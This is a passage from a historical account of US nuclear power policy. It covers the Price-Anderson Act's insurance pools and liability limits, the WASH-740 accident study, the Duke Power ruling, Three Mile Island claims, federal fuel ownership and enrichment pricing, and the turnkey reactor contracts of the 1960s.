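These companies wanted something from Congress, so they had reason to exaggerate their worry about insurance. Dresden and Indian Point both got construction permits in 1956, before Congress had acted, so the lack of insurance did not stop everyone from starting. But the worry was reasonable. Insurers normally set premiums from long records of past accidents, and reactors had almost none. A single accident could also cost insurers far more than they had collected in premiums.

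### The insurers' pools

In March 1955 the AEC gave ten insurance executives security clearances so they could study its records. They reported in June that the possible catastrophe, though remote, was more serious than anything known in industry. By October they thought insurers could probably offer $25 million of liability coverage for each plant.

Even the largest insurers could not alone provide the coverage the atomic industry wanted, so they formed three pools, in which many companies each took a small share of every risk. Stock companies, which belong to shareholders, set up one pool for property damage and another for liability. Mutual companies, which belong to their policyholders, set up the third, which covered both. A stock company had to put at least $25,000 of its own money at risk to join. By May 1956 the pools expected to offer a total of $60 million to $65 million per plant.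 Insurers had never made more than $15 million available to any other American industry.

In early 1957 the pools quoted annual premiums of $250,000 for Dresden and $130,000 for Yankee. The first million dollars of coverage cost the most because small claims were more likely than huge ones. Each of the next four million cost half as much, and each million above $40 million cost 2.5 percent of the price of the first, with a minimum of $1,000. The insurers admitted that these rates were provisional and promised to recalculate them after ten years and return much of the money if losses stayed low. According to the timeline of their successor, American Nuclear Insurers, the first refund came in the years that followed.

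### How Congress arrived at $500 million

The insurers did not consider liability above $60 million their responsibility. The AEC's staff considered having the government sell extra insurance or reinsure the pools, which means taking over part of their risk for a share of the premiums. Insurers disliked both ideas, so the AEC proposed an indemnity instead. It wanted no ceiling on the indemnity, because the staff could find no realistic basis for choosing one and a ceiling set too low might leave victims without full compensation.

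Senator Anderson, who had run an insurance agency in New Mexico, thought Congress would never pass what he called "a blank check." James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Neither man had an estimate of accident costs to support the figure.

Willard Libby of the AEC then weakened his own agency's case. At hearings in May 1956, he estimated that the worst accident at a reactor producing 100,000 kilowatts of heat would cause $50 million to $200 million of property damage. Anderson asked why a $500 million limit would then not be enough. In June the AEC sent the Joint Committee new figures based on electrical output, which is much lower than heat output for the same reactor. By those figures, an accident at a plant the size of Dresden could cause up to $900 million of damage. The Joint Committee kept the $500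 million limit.

The fight over public power then blocked the indemnity bill. After the House rejected the Gore-Holifield bill for government reactors in July 1956, Democratic leaders there would not bring the indemnity bill to a vote, and Congress adjourned without passing it.

### The WASH-740 accident study

The delay gave the AEC time to prepare a more thorough estimate, which Anderson had requested. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a research center that universities ran for the AEC, did most of the work. The result was the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), usually called WASH-740 after its document number.

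The researchers imagined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about thirty miles from a major city. It had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full stock of radioactive fission products. They worked through three accidents:

- In the first, the fission products escaped from the core but stayed inside the containment. Nobody outside was likely to be hurt, and the only public costs came from evacuation and lost use of land.
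- In the second, the radioactive gases and iodine reached the open air along with 1 percent of the strontium. Between 2 and 900 people died.
- In the third, half of all the fission products reached the open air. Up to 3,400 people died, up to 43,000 were injured, and property damage came to between $500,000 and about $7 billion.

The ranges are wide because the damage depends on the weather and the size of the radioactive particles. The researchers called their numbers rough approximations. They chose pessimistic values where they were unsure, but warned that an extreme combination of conditions could cause more damage than their worst case. An unpublished update in 1964–1965 covered larger reactors and produced higher figures.

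Some of the experts Brookhaven consulted for the study refused to estimate how likely such an accident was. Those who agreed put the chance of a major release outside the containment at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The study cautioned that these estimates had "no demonstrable basis in fact."

It used the most pessimistic of them anyway to compare reactors with cars. With 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident, reactors would kill an average of three Americans a year. Each person's chance of dying this way in a given year would be one in 50 million, compared with about one in 5,000 for a car crash. This was a fair measure of personal danger, but it did not help an insurer much. Car accidents happen every day in fairly steady numbers, while reactor accidents might cost nothing for decades and then billions of dollars at once.

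The bill before Congress provided $560 million, counting private insurance. That was 8 percent of the worst-case estimate of $7 billion in property damage, and claims for deaths and injuries would have reduced the share further. Private insurers could have covered the lowest estimate, $500,000, by themselves.

### The terms of the 1957 Act

WASH-740 supported the AEC's original case for unlimited indemnity, but by then the AEC was willing to accept any bill that could pass. In March 1957, McCune told the Joint Committee that General Electric would stop work on Dresden if the bill failed. Holifield cited the study's worst case in his dissent and argued on the House floor that the real issue was danger to human lives, not money. So few members attended the debate that the House had trouble keeping a quorum. The House passed the bill on a voice vote, and Eisenhower signed it on September 2.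 It included Anderson's new rules on safety reviews and hearings.

The owner of a large reactor now had to buy all the liability insurance that private companies would sell, which was then $60 million. The government would pay the next $500 million of claims. If claims exceeded that total, nobody owed the rest, and a federal court would divide the money among the victims.

The protection covered everyone who might be legally responsible, including the designer, the builder and the suppliers. Reitze and Rowe (1987), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, point out that it would even cover an airline whose plane crashed into a reactor. So each supplier didn't need to find its own insurance, and victims could collect from the same fund no matter which company had made the mistake.

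The indemnity moved accident costs from companies to taxpayers, while the liability limit left any costs above it with the victims, unless Congress later decided to help them. The AEC's plan for unlimited indemnity would have protected companies just as well, so the limit mainly protected the federal budget.

### What Congress changed later

The Act let the government cover reactors licensed in its first ten years, and each of those reactors kept its coverage for life. Congress therefore had to renew the Act periodically to give new plants the same protection, and it made most of the important changes during these renewals.

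The first set, in 1965 and 1966, dealt with the difficulty of winning a lawsuit. State laws differed on whether victims had to prove that a company had been careless. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1978 review of the Act's history, Congress wanted a uniform standard without rewriting state law. Congress made companies give up most of their legal defenses after a serious accident, so victims would not have to prove fault.

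Reitze and Rowe think this waiver was worth less than it seemed. It applied only if the AEC, or later the NRC, declared the accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," and no court could review that decision. Victims still had to prove that radiation had caused their injuries, which is hard when a cancer appears years later and has other possible causes. In a trial over fallout from atomic tests in Nevada, only ten of the twenty-four typical claims chosen by the two sides' lawyers succeeded.

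The 1975 amendments changed who would pay for a large reactor accident. Congress had passed a similar bill the year before, but President Gerald Ford vetoed it because one section let Congress cancel the law without his signature. The White House's *12/31/75 HR8631 Price-Anderson Act Amendments* (1975), a file of agency advice on the second bill, explains that if an accident cost more than private insurance would cover, the owner of every large reactor in the country would owe up to $5 million per reactor. Owners paid none of this in advance, and the law called the payments deferred, or retrospective, premiums.

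Each new reactor added $5 million to the fund and reduced the government's share by the same amount. Once private insurance had reached $160 million, eighty reactors were enough to reach the $560 million limit. After that, the limit rose with every new reactor.

The table shows the money available for one accident at a large reactor, in millions of dollars. The figures for 1957 and 1978 come from the Supreme Court, those for 1975 from the White House file, and those for 1987 from Reitze and Rowe. The last row uses the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and leaves out a possible 5 percent surcharge on the owners.

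| Year | Private insurance | Reactor owners | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 0 | 500 | 560 |
| 1975, before the change | 125 | 0 | 435 | 560 |
| 1978 | 140 | 315 | 105 | 560 |
| 1987 | 160 | 540 | 0 | 700 |
| 2025 | 500 | 15,010 | 0 | 15,510 |

Between 1957 and 1987, the limit rose 25 percent while the cost of living rose 278 percent, so victims had much less protection in real terms. In 1988, two years after the Chernobyl disaster, Congress raised the most an owner could owe from $5 million to $63 million per reactor and tied the figure to inflation. Brown (2021), in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*, says this lifted the limit to about $7.3 billion. Congress also added coverage for precautionary evacuations.

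The authority to cover new plants lapsed in 1987–1988 and again for most of the time between August 2002 and August 2005. The lapses had little effect because existing plants stayed covered and utilities were not ordering new ones. The 2005 renewal ran to the end of 2025.

In 2021 the NRC recommended renewing the Price-Anderson Act for only ten years because new types of reactor were about to enter service, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress instead extended it by forty years in 2024, to the end of 2065. The long extension gives developers certainty but removes the deadlines that had made Congress review the Act.

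One part of the 1957 arrangement has hardly changed. For a reactor that generates less than 100 megawatts of electricity, the liability limit is still $560 million. The owner needs no more than $74 million of insurance, and the government would pay the rest. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a NuScale plant design with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. A single policy would cover all six, and the plant's owner would owe no retrospective premiums. The government could therefore owe at least $486 million for an accident there, but nothing for one at a conventional plant.

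### Duke Power and the constitutional challenge

In 1973 an environmental group, a labor union and forty people living near two nuclear plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas sued to overturn the liability limit. They argued that it put their property at risk without assuring them of fair compensation.

To get into court, the plaintiffs had to show that the Act was already harming them. They pointed to effects of Duke's plants, such as warmer lakes and small releases of radiation, and argued that Duke would not finish the plants without the Act. Duke had supported this argument in 1975, when it urged Congress to renew the Act and wrote that its suppliers were asking for the right to cancel their contracts if the liability limit ended.

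The district judge struck down the limit in 1977. He found that $560 million bore no rational relation to the possible losses, that the limit encouraged carelessness, and that victims got nothing in return for the rights they lost. He also thought it unfair to make the people near a plant bear the cost of something that benefited everyone.

The Supreme Court reversed him in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Chief Justice Warren Burger treated the limit as an ordinary economic regulation, for which Congress needed only a rational reason, and encouraging private nuclear power was enough. He admitted that any figure would be arbitrary, since nobody could know what an accident would cost. But experts thought an accident above the limit extremely unlikely, and in 1975 Congress had promised to "take whatever action is deemed necessary" if one happened. Burger also thought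 a guaranteed fund, with no need to prove fault, was a fair exchange for the right to sue a company that might go bankrupt.

The ruling settled whether Congress could set such a limit but left open whether the limit was high enough. Burger relied heavily on the promise of further help, which did not commit Congress to any amount. Reitze and Rowe report that Frederick Bernthal, an NRC commissioner in the 1980s, thought Congress was very unlikely to make taxpayers pay the extra compensation.

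### A $2 billion accident today

Suppose an accident at a large reactor caused $2 billion of damage to the public. With the Congressional Research Service's figures, the bill would divide as follows:

1. The plant's own policy would pay the first $500 million. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for this coverage at about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor.
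2. The other $1.5 billion would fall equally on the 95 reactors in the program, at about $15.8 million each. A company with ten reactors would owe about $158 million, even if the accident happened at a competitor's plant.
3. Owners could pay this within a year, because the law caps their payments at $24.7 million per reactor per year.
4. The government would pay nothing.

Each reactor's share would be only a tenth of the maximum of $158 million ($165.9 million with the surcharge). If owners had to pay the maximum, the annual cap would spread their payments over almost seven years, so some victims might have to wait.

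The total limit, with the surcharge, is about $16.3 billion. WASH-740's worst case of $7 billion would be roughly $80 billion in 2025 prices, so the fund would cover about a fifth of it, compared with 8 percent in 1957. The 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Because three reactors released radiation there, the Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, about half the cost.

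### Payments after Three Mile Island

The Act's biggest test so far came on March 28, 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The insurers were ready to help by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. They advanced money for living expenses and asked people to return what they did not use. Some families sent money back, several thousand dollars in all. The insurers also paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

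Later claims took much longer, and the last lawsuits ended in 2003, twenty-four years after the accident. The insurers settled a class-action suit over economic losses, but about 2,000 people also sued over their health. In 1996 a federal judge ruled against the first group of these plaintiffs chosen for trial because they could not show that they had received enough radiation to cause their illnesses. The NRC had decided in 1980 that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the 1966 waiver of defenses never applied.

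According to the NRC, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident. That was about half of the $140 million in private coverage available, so neither the other reactor owners nor the government had to contribute. Price-Anderson worked well for people who needed help with hotel bills or short-term lost wages. The accident was a poor test of the rest of the system, because the containment kept in most of the radioactive material and the costs outside the plant were fairly small.

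### How large is the subsidy?

Critics call the limit a subsidy because reactor owners do not have to insure against the most expensive accidents. The government has never had to pay an accident claim for a commercial power reactor, but its free guarantee can still be valuable to the owners.

Prices from the 1950s give a rough idea of the original value. The government charged $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of heat output, which came to $18,900 for Dresden. At the pools' minimum rate of $1,000 per million dollars, the same $500 million of coverage would have cost $500,000 a year, if anyone had been willing to sell it. The difference of about $480,000 may overstate the value, because the insurers expected to refund much of their premiums, but it leaves out the value of the liability limit.

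Economists have since estimated the subsidy more carefully, but their results differ widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year under the 1988 rules. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes found a flaw in their model in 1998 and cut the figure to about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000, equal to less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

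Estimates of the subsidy differ so much because it depends on accidents that are both very rare and very expensive. WASH-740's worst case left about $6.4 billion uncovered. If the chance of that accident was one in 100,000 per year, the average uncovered loss was $64,000 per reactor a year, but if it was one in a billion, the loss was about $6. No country has had enough severe accidents to settle which figure is closer, and a small change in the assumed probability affects the estimate more than any provision of the Act.

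Reitze and Rowe also object that the subsidy comes from people living near a reactor, who carry the uncovered risk, while the customers who benefit from cheaper electricity may live far away. Neighbors cannot protect themselves by buying their own insurance, because American property policies exclude nuclear accidents.

### Does the limit make companies less careful?

A company that will not pay for the worst accidents has less reason to prevent them. For this reason, Holifield warned in 1956 that the bill would let private companies take undue risks with public safety. Burger answered this argument in the *Duke Power* ruling, writing that the limit did not change the licensing process and that the utility would probably suffer the largest loss.

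Three Mile Island supports Burger's second point. The owners lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months, and cleaning it up cost about $1 billion, many times what the insurers paid to the public. The argument is a little weaker today, because the NRC responded to that cleanup by requiring owners to insure against damage on their own sites, now for at least $1.06 billion.

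The argument also does not work for suppliers, who do not own the plant and have much less to lose. Reitze and Rowe think utilities still have a strong incentive to be careful but that builders may not. In 1988 Congress considered making the contractors who run the Energy Department's nuclear sites repay the government for accidents caused by gross negligence or willful misconduct. It chose instead to add civil and criminal penalties for breaking safety rules. Brown, writing for a group of these contractors, argues that if they had to repay the government, careful companies would refuse the work and leave it to less responsible firms with little to lose.

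The retrospective premiums may have the opposite effect. Since 1975 every owner has had to help pay for a serious accident at any other plant, which gives each company a reason to care how the others run their reactors. But the possibility that a bad accident would lead the public to demand that every plant close is a much stronger incentive.

### Limited compensation or a bankrupt company?

Victims of an accident might not be fully compensated without the Act either, though opponents of the limit often compare it with full compensation. A utility that had lost its main asset could go bankrupt long before it had paid everyone. Reitze and Rowe, who are critical of the Act, concede that in 1987 a bankrupt utility's victims might have been able to collect only from its $160 million insurance policy, compared with the $700 million available under the Act.

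They object more strongly to the deferred premiums, which they say create only an illusion of coverage because nobody sets the money aside. They want utilities to build up a compensation fund in advance. Their objection seems too strong for a moderate accident, since most owners could raise $16 million per reactor. The 1975 amendments also let the NRC guarantee the payments and, if an owner failed to pay, recover the money through claims on its property and revenue.

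The bankruptcy defense justifies the insurance and the shared fund, but not the limit. Congress could have kept both and still let victims pursue the responsible company's remaining assets. It chose the limit because suppliers and investors would not risk those assets, and in 1957 it had no proof that they would change their minds. By 2025 most of the compensation came from the industry instead of the government, but victims of a very large accident would still have to rely on Congress for the rest.

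## Government ownership of nuclear fuel until 1964

Under the 1954 Act, a company could own a reactor but not its fuel. The federal government also owned any plutonium that formed inside a private reactor, so the company could not sell it. Instead, the U.S. Congress required the AEC to pay the company a "fair price" for producing it.

Companies could still own natural uranium, but they needed a license to transfer it after it was mined. Enriching it made it special nuclear material, and in 1954 only the AEC had enrichment plants.

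### Why the government kept title

The Joint Committee had insisted on federal title partly because, according to Mazuzan and Walker, Congress would probably have refused to put weapons material in private hands. The 1954 Act called federal title "essential to the common defense and security."

The AEC and most of the industry had objected to government ownership on practical grounds. The government would have to pay for a growing stock of uranium in reactors it did not own, and utilities could not use the fuel as collateral for loans.

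Government ownership of the fuel probably added little protection against misuse. Other parts of the Act made it a crime to possess the fuel without permission and barred the AEC from distributing it on terms that would let a user build a weapon. These rules would have worked just as well for privately owned fuel, and Congress relied on similar ones after 1964.

### How the lease worked

A reactor owner got its fuel in five steps:

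1. **Allocation.** Each year the President decided how much special nuclear material the AEC could distribute. In February 1956, Eisenhower made 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 available for lease in the United States. To see how much of this a reactor would use up, the AEC worked out the equivalent amount of weapons-grade uranium.
2. **Delivery.** The AEC supplied enriched uranium as uranium hexafluoride, the compound its enrichment plants used. The company paid to have it made into fuel rods.
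3. **Use charge.** The company paid an annual rent, which in the 1950s was 4 percent of the material's value. The Act required this charge for commercial licenses but made it optional for research licenses, so the AEC could waive it for the demonstration plants.
4. **Payment for material consumed.** The company also paid for the uranium-235 that its reactor used up.
5. **Return.** A chemical plant separated the leftover uranium and the plutonium from the spent fuel. The AEC gave the company credit for the uranium-235 and paid for the plutonium, at a price it could guarantee for up to seven years.

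In late 1956 the AEC priced uranium enriched to 20 percent at about $16 per gram of uranium-235. It also offered foreign partners $12 per gram for their plutonium. The table applies these prices to an invented fuel load for a small reactor, with 500 kilograms of uranium, including 100 kilograms of uranium-235. The company keeps the load for two years, during which the reactor consumes 15 kilograms of uranium-235 and makes 2 kilograms of plutonium.

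| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the load | 100,000 grams × $16 | $1,600,000 |
| Use charge | 4 percent of the value × 2 years | $128,000 |
| Uranium-235 consumed | 15,000 grams × $16 | $240,000 |
| Credit for plutonium | 2,000 grams × $12 | −$24,000 |
| Net bill | $128,000 + $240,000 − $24,000 | $344,000 |

The calculation ignores that the returned uranium would be less enriched and so worth slightly less per gram. It also leaves out the cost of making and reprocessing the fuel rods.

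The company benefited mainly by not having to raise $1.6 million to buy the fuel. If its investors expected a return of 8 percent, financing the purchase would have cost $128,000 a year, twice the use charge.

### What ownership gave the government

As owner, the AEC kept accounts of the material wherever it went. Price, the AEC's head of licensing, sent one company fifty copies of the transfer form, enough for about ten transfers. The company also had to report its holdings every June 30 and after any month in which it received or shipped material.

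These accounts did not always balance. In 1965 the AEC could not account for about 200 pounds of highly enriched uranium at a private fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. It found no evidence of theft but could not explain the whole loss. Because the government owned the uranium, the company had to pay for what was missing, but federal ownership had not prevented the loss.

Ownership also gave the AEC control over supply. If companies asked for more material than the President had released, the Act required the AEC to favor the work most likely to help basic research, peaceful uses or the country's economic and military strength. A utility had no other supplier, so a refusal would have stopped its project even if the reactor was safe.

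The AEC could also help reactor owners by changing its prices, without asking Congress for a subsidy. In 1955 it had announced a price of $25 per gram for the same 20 percent uranium. At that price, the net bill in the example would have been $551,000, so the 1956 price cut reduced it by more than a third. Waiving the use charge would have reduced it by a similar share again.

The price cut may not have been entirely a subsidy. The AEC had based its 1955 prices on estimates of what enrichment would cost after it finished expanding its plants, and Commissioner Libby pointed out that the actual cost might be lower. But outsiders could not easily check this because the AEC kept some of the costs of its enrichment plants secret.

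The AEC had even more flexibility in setting the price of plutonium, because the Act told it to consider the material's value "for its intended use by the United States," which could include weapons. The AEC could therefore pay a utility more for plutonium than it was worth as reactor fuel. This mattered more for light-water reactors than for the reactor in the example, because their fuel contains a larger share of uranium-238, the source of the plutonium.

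### The Private Ownership Act of 1964

In March 1963, the AEC asked Congress to end federal ownership of nuclear fuel. According to Montange (1986) in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery*, the AEC's main worry was the budget, since every new reactor would need more government uranium. Buck reports that in 1962 the AEC expected nuclear capacity to grow from 5,000 megawatts in 1970 to 40,000 in 1980. The AEC also thought utilities would feel more secure if they owned their fuel.

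Uranium mining companies wanted protection from foreign competition in return. The AEC had been their only important customer, but it had stockpiled more than enough uranium for weapons and wanted to stop buying. Utilities would become the main buyers, and they might prefer cheaper uranium from Canada or South Africa. The AEC offered not to enrich foreign uranium for American reactors until 1975. Dean McGee, chairman of the mining company Kerr-McGee, did not think a statement of the AEC's intentions was enough and asked Congress to put the restriction into law.

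Congress did so, but without a fixed end date. The AEC had to refuse to enrich foreign uranium for American reactors for as long as necessary to keep the domestic uranium industry "viable." Montange, a lawyer who had advised uranium suppliers, suggests that Congress may have chosen this method because a tariff or quota could have broken international trade rules. The State Department warned that the restriction might break them anyway. In 1974 the AEC decided to phase out the restriction between 1978 and 1983.

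President Lyndon Johnson signed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act on August 26, 1964. The old rule was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry," as Johnson (1964) put it in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*. The U.S. Congress (1964) made the change gradually:

- From 1964, companies could own special nuclear material, and the AEC could sell it to them or go on leasing it.
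- From January 1, 1969, companies could have their own uranium enriched in the AEC's plants.
- After December 31, 1970, the AEC could supply power reactors only by sale. Its guarantee to buy their plutonium ended on the same date.
- After June 30, 1973, power reactors could no longer use leased fuel, so their owners had to buy any they still had.

The law therefore eventually required private ownership of fuel for power reactors, rather than just allowing it, which fits the AEC's wish to get the fuel off its budget. Utilities had reason to welcome the long transition, because the government's charge for using the fuel was lower than what they would have paid to borrow the money to buy it.

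The new law also limited the hidden subsidies. During the transition, the guaranteed price for plutonium could not exceed its estimated value as reactor fuel, so the AEC could no longer pay a price based on its value in weapons. The AEC had to sell its uranium at prices that gave the government "reasonable compensation." Companies could now use their fuel as security for loans, with the AEC's consent.

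### Toll enrichment

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, while light-water reactors of the time needed fuel with 2 to 4 percent. Under toll enrichment, a utility bought natural uranium from a mining company, had it converted to uranium hexafluoride and delivered it to the AEC, which enriched it for a fee and returned the product. The utility owned the uranium but relied on the government to enrich it, because the government owned the only three enrichment plants in the country.

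The AEC charged for enrichment by the "separative work unit," a measure of the effort needed to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. If the waste contains 0.2 percent uranium-235, producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 3 percent takes about 5.5 kilograms of natural uranium and 4.3 units of work. At the AEC's 1967 price of $26 per unit, enriching that kilogram cost about $112.

A fair price for enrichment was hard to determine because the AEC had built its enrichment plants for the weapons program, and utilities at first needed only a small part of their capacity. In 1966 the AEC decided to charge part of the cost of the unused capacity to national defense. Utilities would pay the full cost of the plants once they were running at about three-quarters of capacity. This was reasonable, since the utilities had not asked for such large plants, but it also gave them cheaper enrichment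 at first than a new private plant could have offered.

President Richard Nixon wanted to sell the plants. In 1969 he asked the AEC to run them more like a business, and the agency proposed prices that would give a private company a profit. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that this went beyond what the 1964 law allowed. Congress then amended the law to say that prices should recover the government's costs.

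Prices rose anyway. When the AEC proposed to charge $32 per unit, GAO found that the proposal included higher estimates for electricity, plant improvements and interest, along with a 15 percent margin for unexpected costs. In the mid-1970s the agency that had taken over the plants calculated that a commercial-style price would be $76. GAO thought the agency's assumptions were reasonable but said other equally reasonable ones would give a higher or lower price. The agency had no American competitor, so there was no market price to compare with its figure.

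### What stayed under federal control

The 1964 law ended the government's automatic ownership of nuclear fuel, but companies needed a license to own, hold or transfer it and still had to account for it. The AEC could take privately owned fuel if it paid compensation. It had less power to punish careless licensees, and in January 1969 it asked Congress for authority to fine them, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Omnibus Legislation-1969* (1969).

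Exports required an agreement between the United States and the receiving country or organization, and Congress set limits on some of them. A witness at a 1974 congressional hearing explained that the AEC could supply Euratom, the European atomic energy organization, with enough uranium-235 to fuel 35,000 megawatts of power reactors, plus 25,000 kilograms for other peaceful purposes.

The government kept control of enrichment much longer than it kept ownership of fuel. In 1973 the AEC tried to make room for private enrichment plants by refusing to build new ones itself. It also made utilities order enrichment eight years in advance, and in 1974 it stopped taking new orders. Utilities rushed to reserve more enrichment than they turned out to need, and foreign governments began building their own plants. No American company built one, and in 1975 the federal government decided to add capacity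 after all.

Demand then fell far short of the forecasts. By 1986, the Department of Energy, which had taken over the plants, was proposing to write off about $4 billion of the $7.5 billion the government had invested in them. It also owed more than $1 billion for electricity it had ordered from the TVA but did not use. Montange argues that taxpayers were in effect subsidizing either the utilities or the contractors who had built the unnecessary capacity.

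Congress moved the enrichment business to a government corporation, the United States Enrichment Corporation, in 1993. The government sold it to private investors in 1998 for about $1.9 billion. The corporation also bought uranium from dismantled Soviet weapons under an agreement with Russia, which the U.S. Code (2014) dates to February 1993. After the sale, this role gave the company conflicting aims. The government wanted it to buy the Russian uranium to keep it out of bombs, but shareholders would lose money if the purchases cost more than the company's own production.

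The company inherited old plants that used enormous amounts of electricity. It closed the last of them in 2013, filed for bankruptcy the next year, and later emerged as Centrus Energy. The country's largest working enrichment plant is now in New Mexico and operates under an NRC license. It belongs to Urenco, a European company partly owned by the British and Dutch governments.

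## Fixed-price reactor contracts and the order boom of the 1960s

By 1962 American utilities could own reactors, lease fuel from the government and get indemnity against accident claims, but they had ordered no reactors in 1960 and only one each in 1961 and 1962. General Electric and Westinghouse revived orders by offering to build complete plants for a fixed price, and in 1966 and 1967 utilities ordered 52 reactors. Both companies lost heavily on the fixed-price plants.

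### The last subsidized light-water plants

Engineers expected large reactors to cost less per kilowatt than the AEC's demonstration plants, but utilities did not want to risk building the first. In 1962 the Joint Committee set aside $20 million of the AEC's money to help.

Two utilities accepted. Connecticut Yankee, a group of New England companies, ordered a 550-megawatt plant that December, more than twice the size of any reactor then running. Southern California Edison ordered the 375-megawatt San Onofre plant a month later. Westinghouse built both under turnkey contracts, which made the company responsible for the design, the construction and the licenses. These contracts usually set a fixed price for everything except interest during construction. Utilities had normally hired equipment makers and an engineering firm separately and paid for any cost overruns themselves.

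After the subsidy, the two plants cost their owners about $180 per kilowatt, according to Montgomery and Quirk. A coal plant cost $110 to $160. A reactor's fuel was cheaper, but neither utility expected its plant to produce cheaper power than coal or oil.

### Oyster Creek

General Electric's last reactor sale had been in 1961, for a project at Bodega Bay, California, that faced strong public opposition. In 1963 the company bid against Westinghouse and the makers of conventional plants for a 515-megawatt unit at Oyster Creek, New Jersey. Walker's chapter *The Nuclear Industry and the Bandwagon Market* quotes a magazine report that the contract was "almost a must" for General Electric. It won with a turnkey price of $66 million, or about $132 per kilowatt, and no AEC subsidy. The buyer, Jersey Central Power and Light, announced the deal in December.

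A rough calculation shows why this price mattered. A kilowatt of capacity running at 80 percent of its maximum, the usual assumption at the time, produces 7,008 kilowatt-hours a year. The calculation assumes the owner must earn 16 percent of the construction cost each year to cover interest, profit, taxes and depreciation, the rate Montgomery and Quirk use for the 1970s. The fuel costs in the table are those new plants actually paid in 1969, in mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour. The table omits other operating costs because they were nearly the same for both kinds of plant.

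| Plant | Construction cost per kilowatt | Construction, mills per kilowatt-hour | Fuel, mills per kilowatt-hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor at San Onofre's price | $180 | 4.11 | 1.72 | 5.83 |
| Reactor at Oyster Creek's price | $132 | 3.01 | 1.72 | 4.73 |
| Cheapest coal plant | $110 | 2.51 | 2.65 | 5.16 |
| Most expensive coal plant | $160 | 3.65 | 2.65 | 6.30 |

A reactor at San Onofre's price was cheaper than only the more expensive coal plants, but one at Oyster Creek's price was cheaper than all of them. Jersey Central's own forecast was even lower, at under 4 mills in total. Cowan (1990) points out in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that this was 60 percent below what the AEC had quoted in 1962. Jersey Central published its reasoning in early 1964, having found the reactor cheaper than either a coal plant on the same site or one beside a mine in western Pennsylvania.

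Oyster Creek's lead over coal was narrow. In the example, the cheapest coal plant would match it if the plant's fuel cost fell by 16 percent, and coal companies cut their prices when a utility was considering a reactor. Some also charged less for coal at the utility's existing plants. A utility could therefore get cheaper coal by threatening to build a reactor, without building one, and only two utilities announced reactors in 1964.

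Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, told President Johnson that Oyster Creek was an "economic breakthrough." Philip Sporn, a former president of American Electric Power, disagreed when the Joint Committee asked his opinion. He thought the price reflected unusually fierce competition between two manufacturers, and noted that General Electric had extrapolated it from smaller plants instead of basing it on experience.

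### Why the manufacturers accepted losses

General Electric expected to lose money on Oyster Creek. By 1959 it had 14,000 employees working on nuclear projects, and it needed customers. According to one account that Montgomery and Quirk describe, its engineers thought two more plants of the same kind would lower costs enough for the company to break even on all three. Westinghouse then had to match the price.

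General Electric based its optimism on economies of scale and the learning curve, two ideas that had worked elsewhere. Its price list offered a 300-megawatt plant for $45.6 million and a 1,000-megawatt plant for $103 million, so the larger plant would cost about a third less per kilowatt (Wise 2024, *The Old GE, 1886-1986*). As for the learning curve, wartime shipbuilders had found that the cost of a ship fell by perhaps 10 to 20 percent each time they doubled the number they had built.

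Some of General Electric's experts had doubts. Karl Cohen, its leading nuclear scientist, suggested in 1963 that the company solve the problems of each reactor size before selling the next. Charlie Elston, a turbine engineer, later complained that the executives in charge had come from the appliance business and did not realize that reactors were different.

Montgomery and Quirk doubt that the contracts were simply a loss leader. Westinghouse blamed its overruns mainly on changes after 1966, by which time the manufacturers had stopped offering fixed prices. Labor costs, for example, had been rising about 5 percent a year but then began rising 30 percent. Montgomery and Quirk think the manufacturers were paying for private demonstration projects. A manufacturer could profit from proving that large reactors worked, but a utility could better bear the risk of rising costs because it could usually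 pass them on to its customers. Their account helps explain why the losses were so large and why the fixed prices ended, but General Electric still knew it was selling the first plant below cost.

General Electric withdrew its offer in June 1966, and Westinghouse soon did the same. Montgomery and Quirk compare what utilities reported paying with the AEC's 1974 estimates of what the plants had cost to build:

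| Manufacturer | Plants | Reported by utilities | Estimated cost | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric | 7 | $773 million | $1,381 million | $608 million |
| Westinghouse | 6 | $478 million | $949 million | $471 million |
| Total | 13 | $1,251 million | $2,330 million | $1,079 million |

Company executives gave a RAND researcher, William Mooz, a similar total of about $1 billion, while Walker says only that the losses were in the hundreds of millions. The AEC's estimates are uncertain for individual plants. They show Westinghouse losing $91 million on San Onofre and Connecticut Yankee, but one of its executives told Mooz that the company had made a profit on both.

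Historians also disagree about the number of turnkey plants. Montgomery and Quirk follow Mooz in counting 13. The AEC's cost study also lists 13 but includes Indian Point 2 instead of Connecticut Yankee. Gillespie and colleagues count 14 and explain that some lists leave out a plant whose contract capped the price without fixing it. A federal list of 25 includes demonstration reactors from the 1950s.

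### The orders arrive

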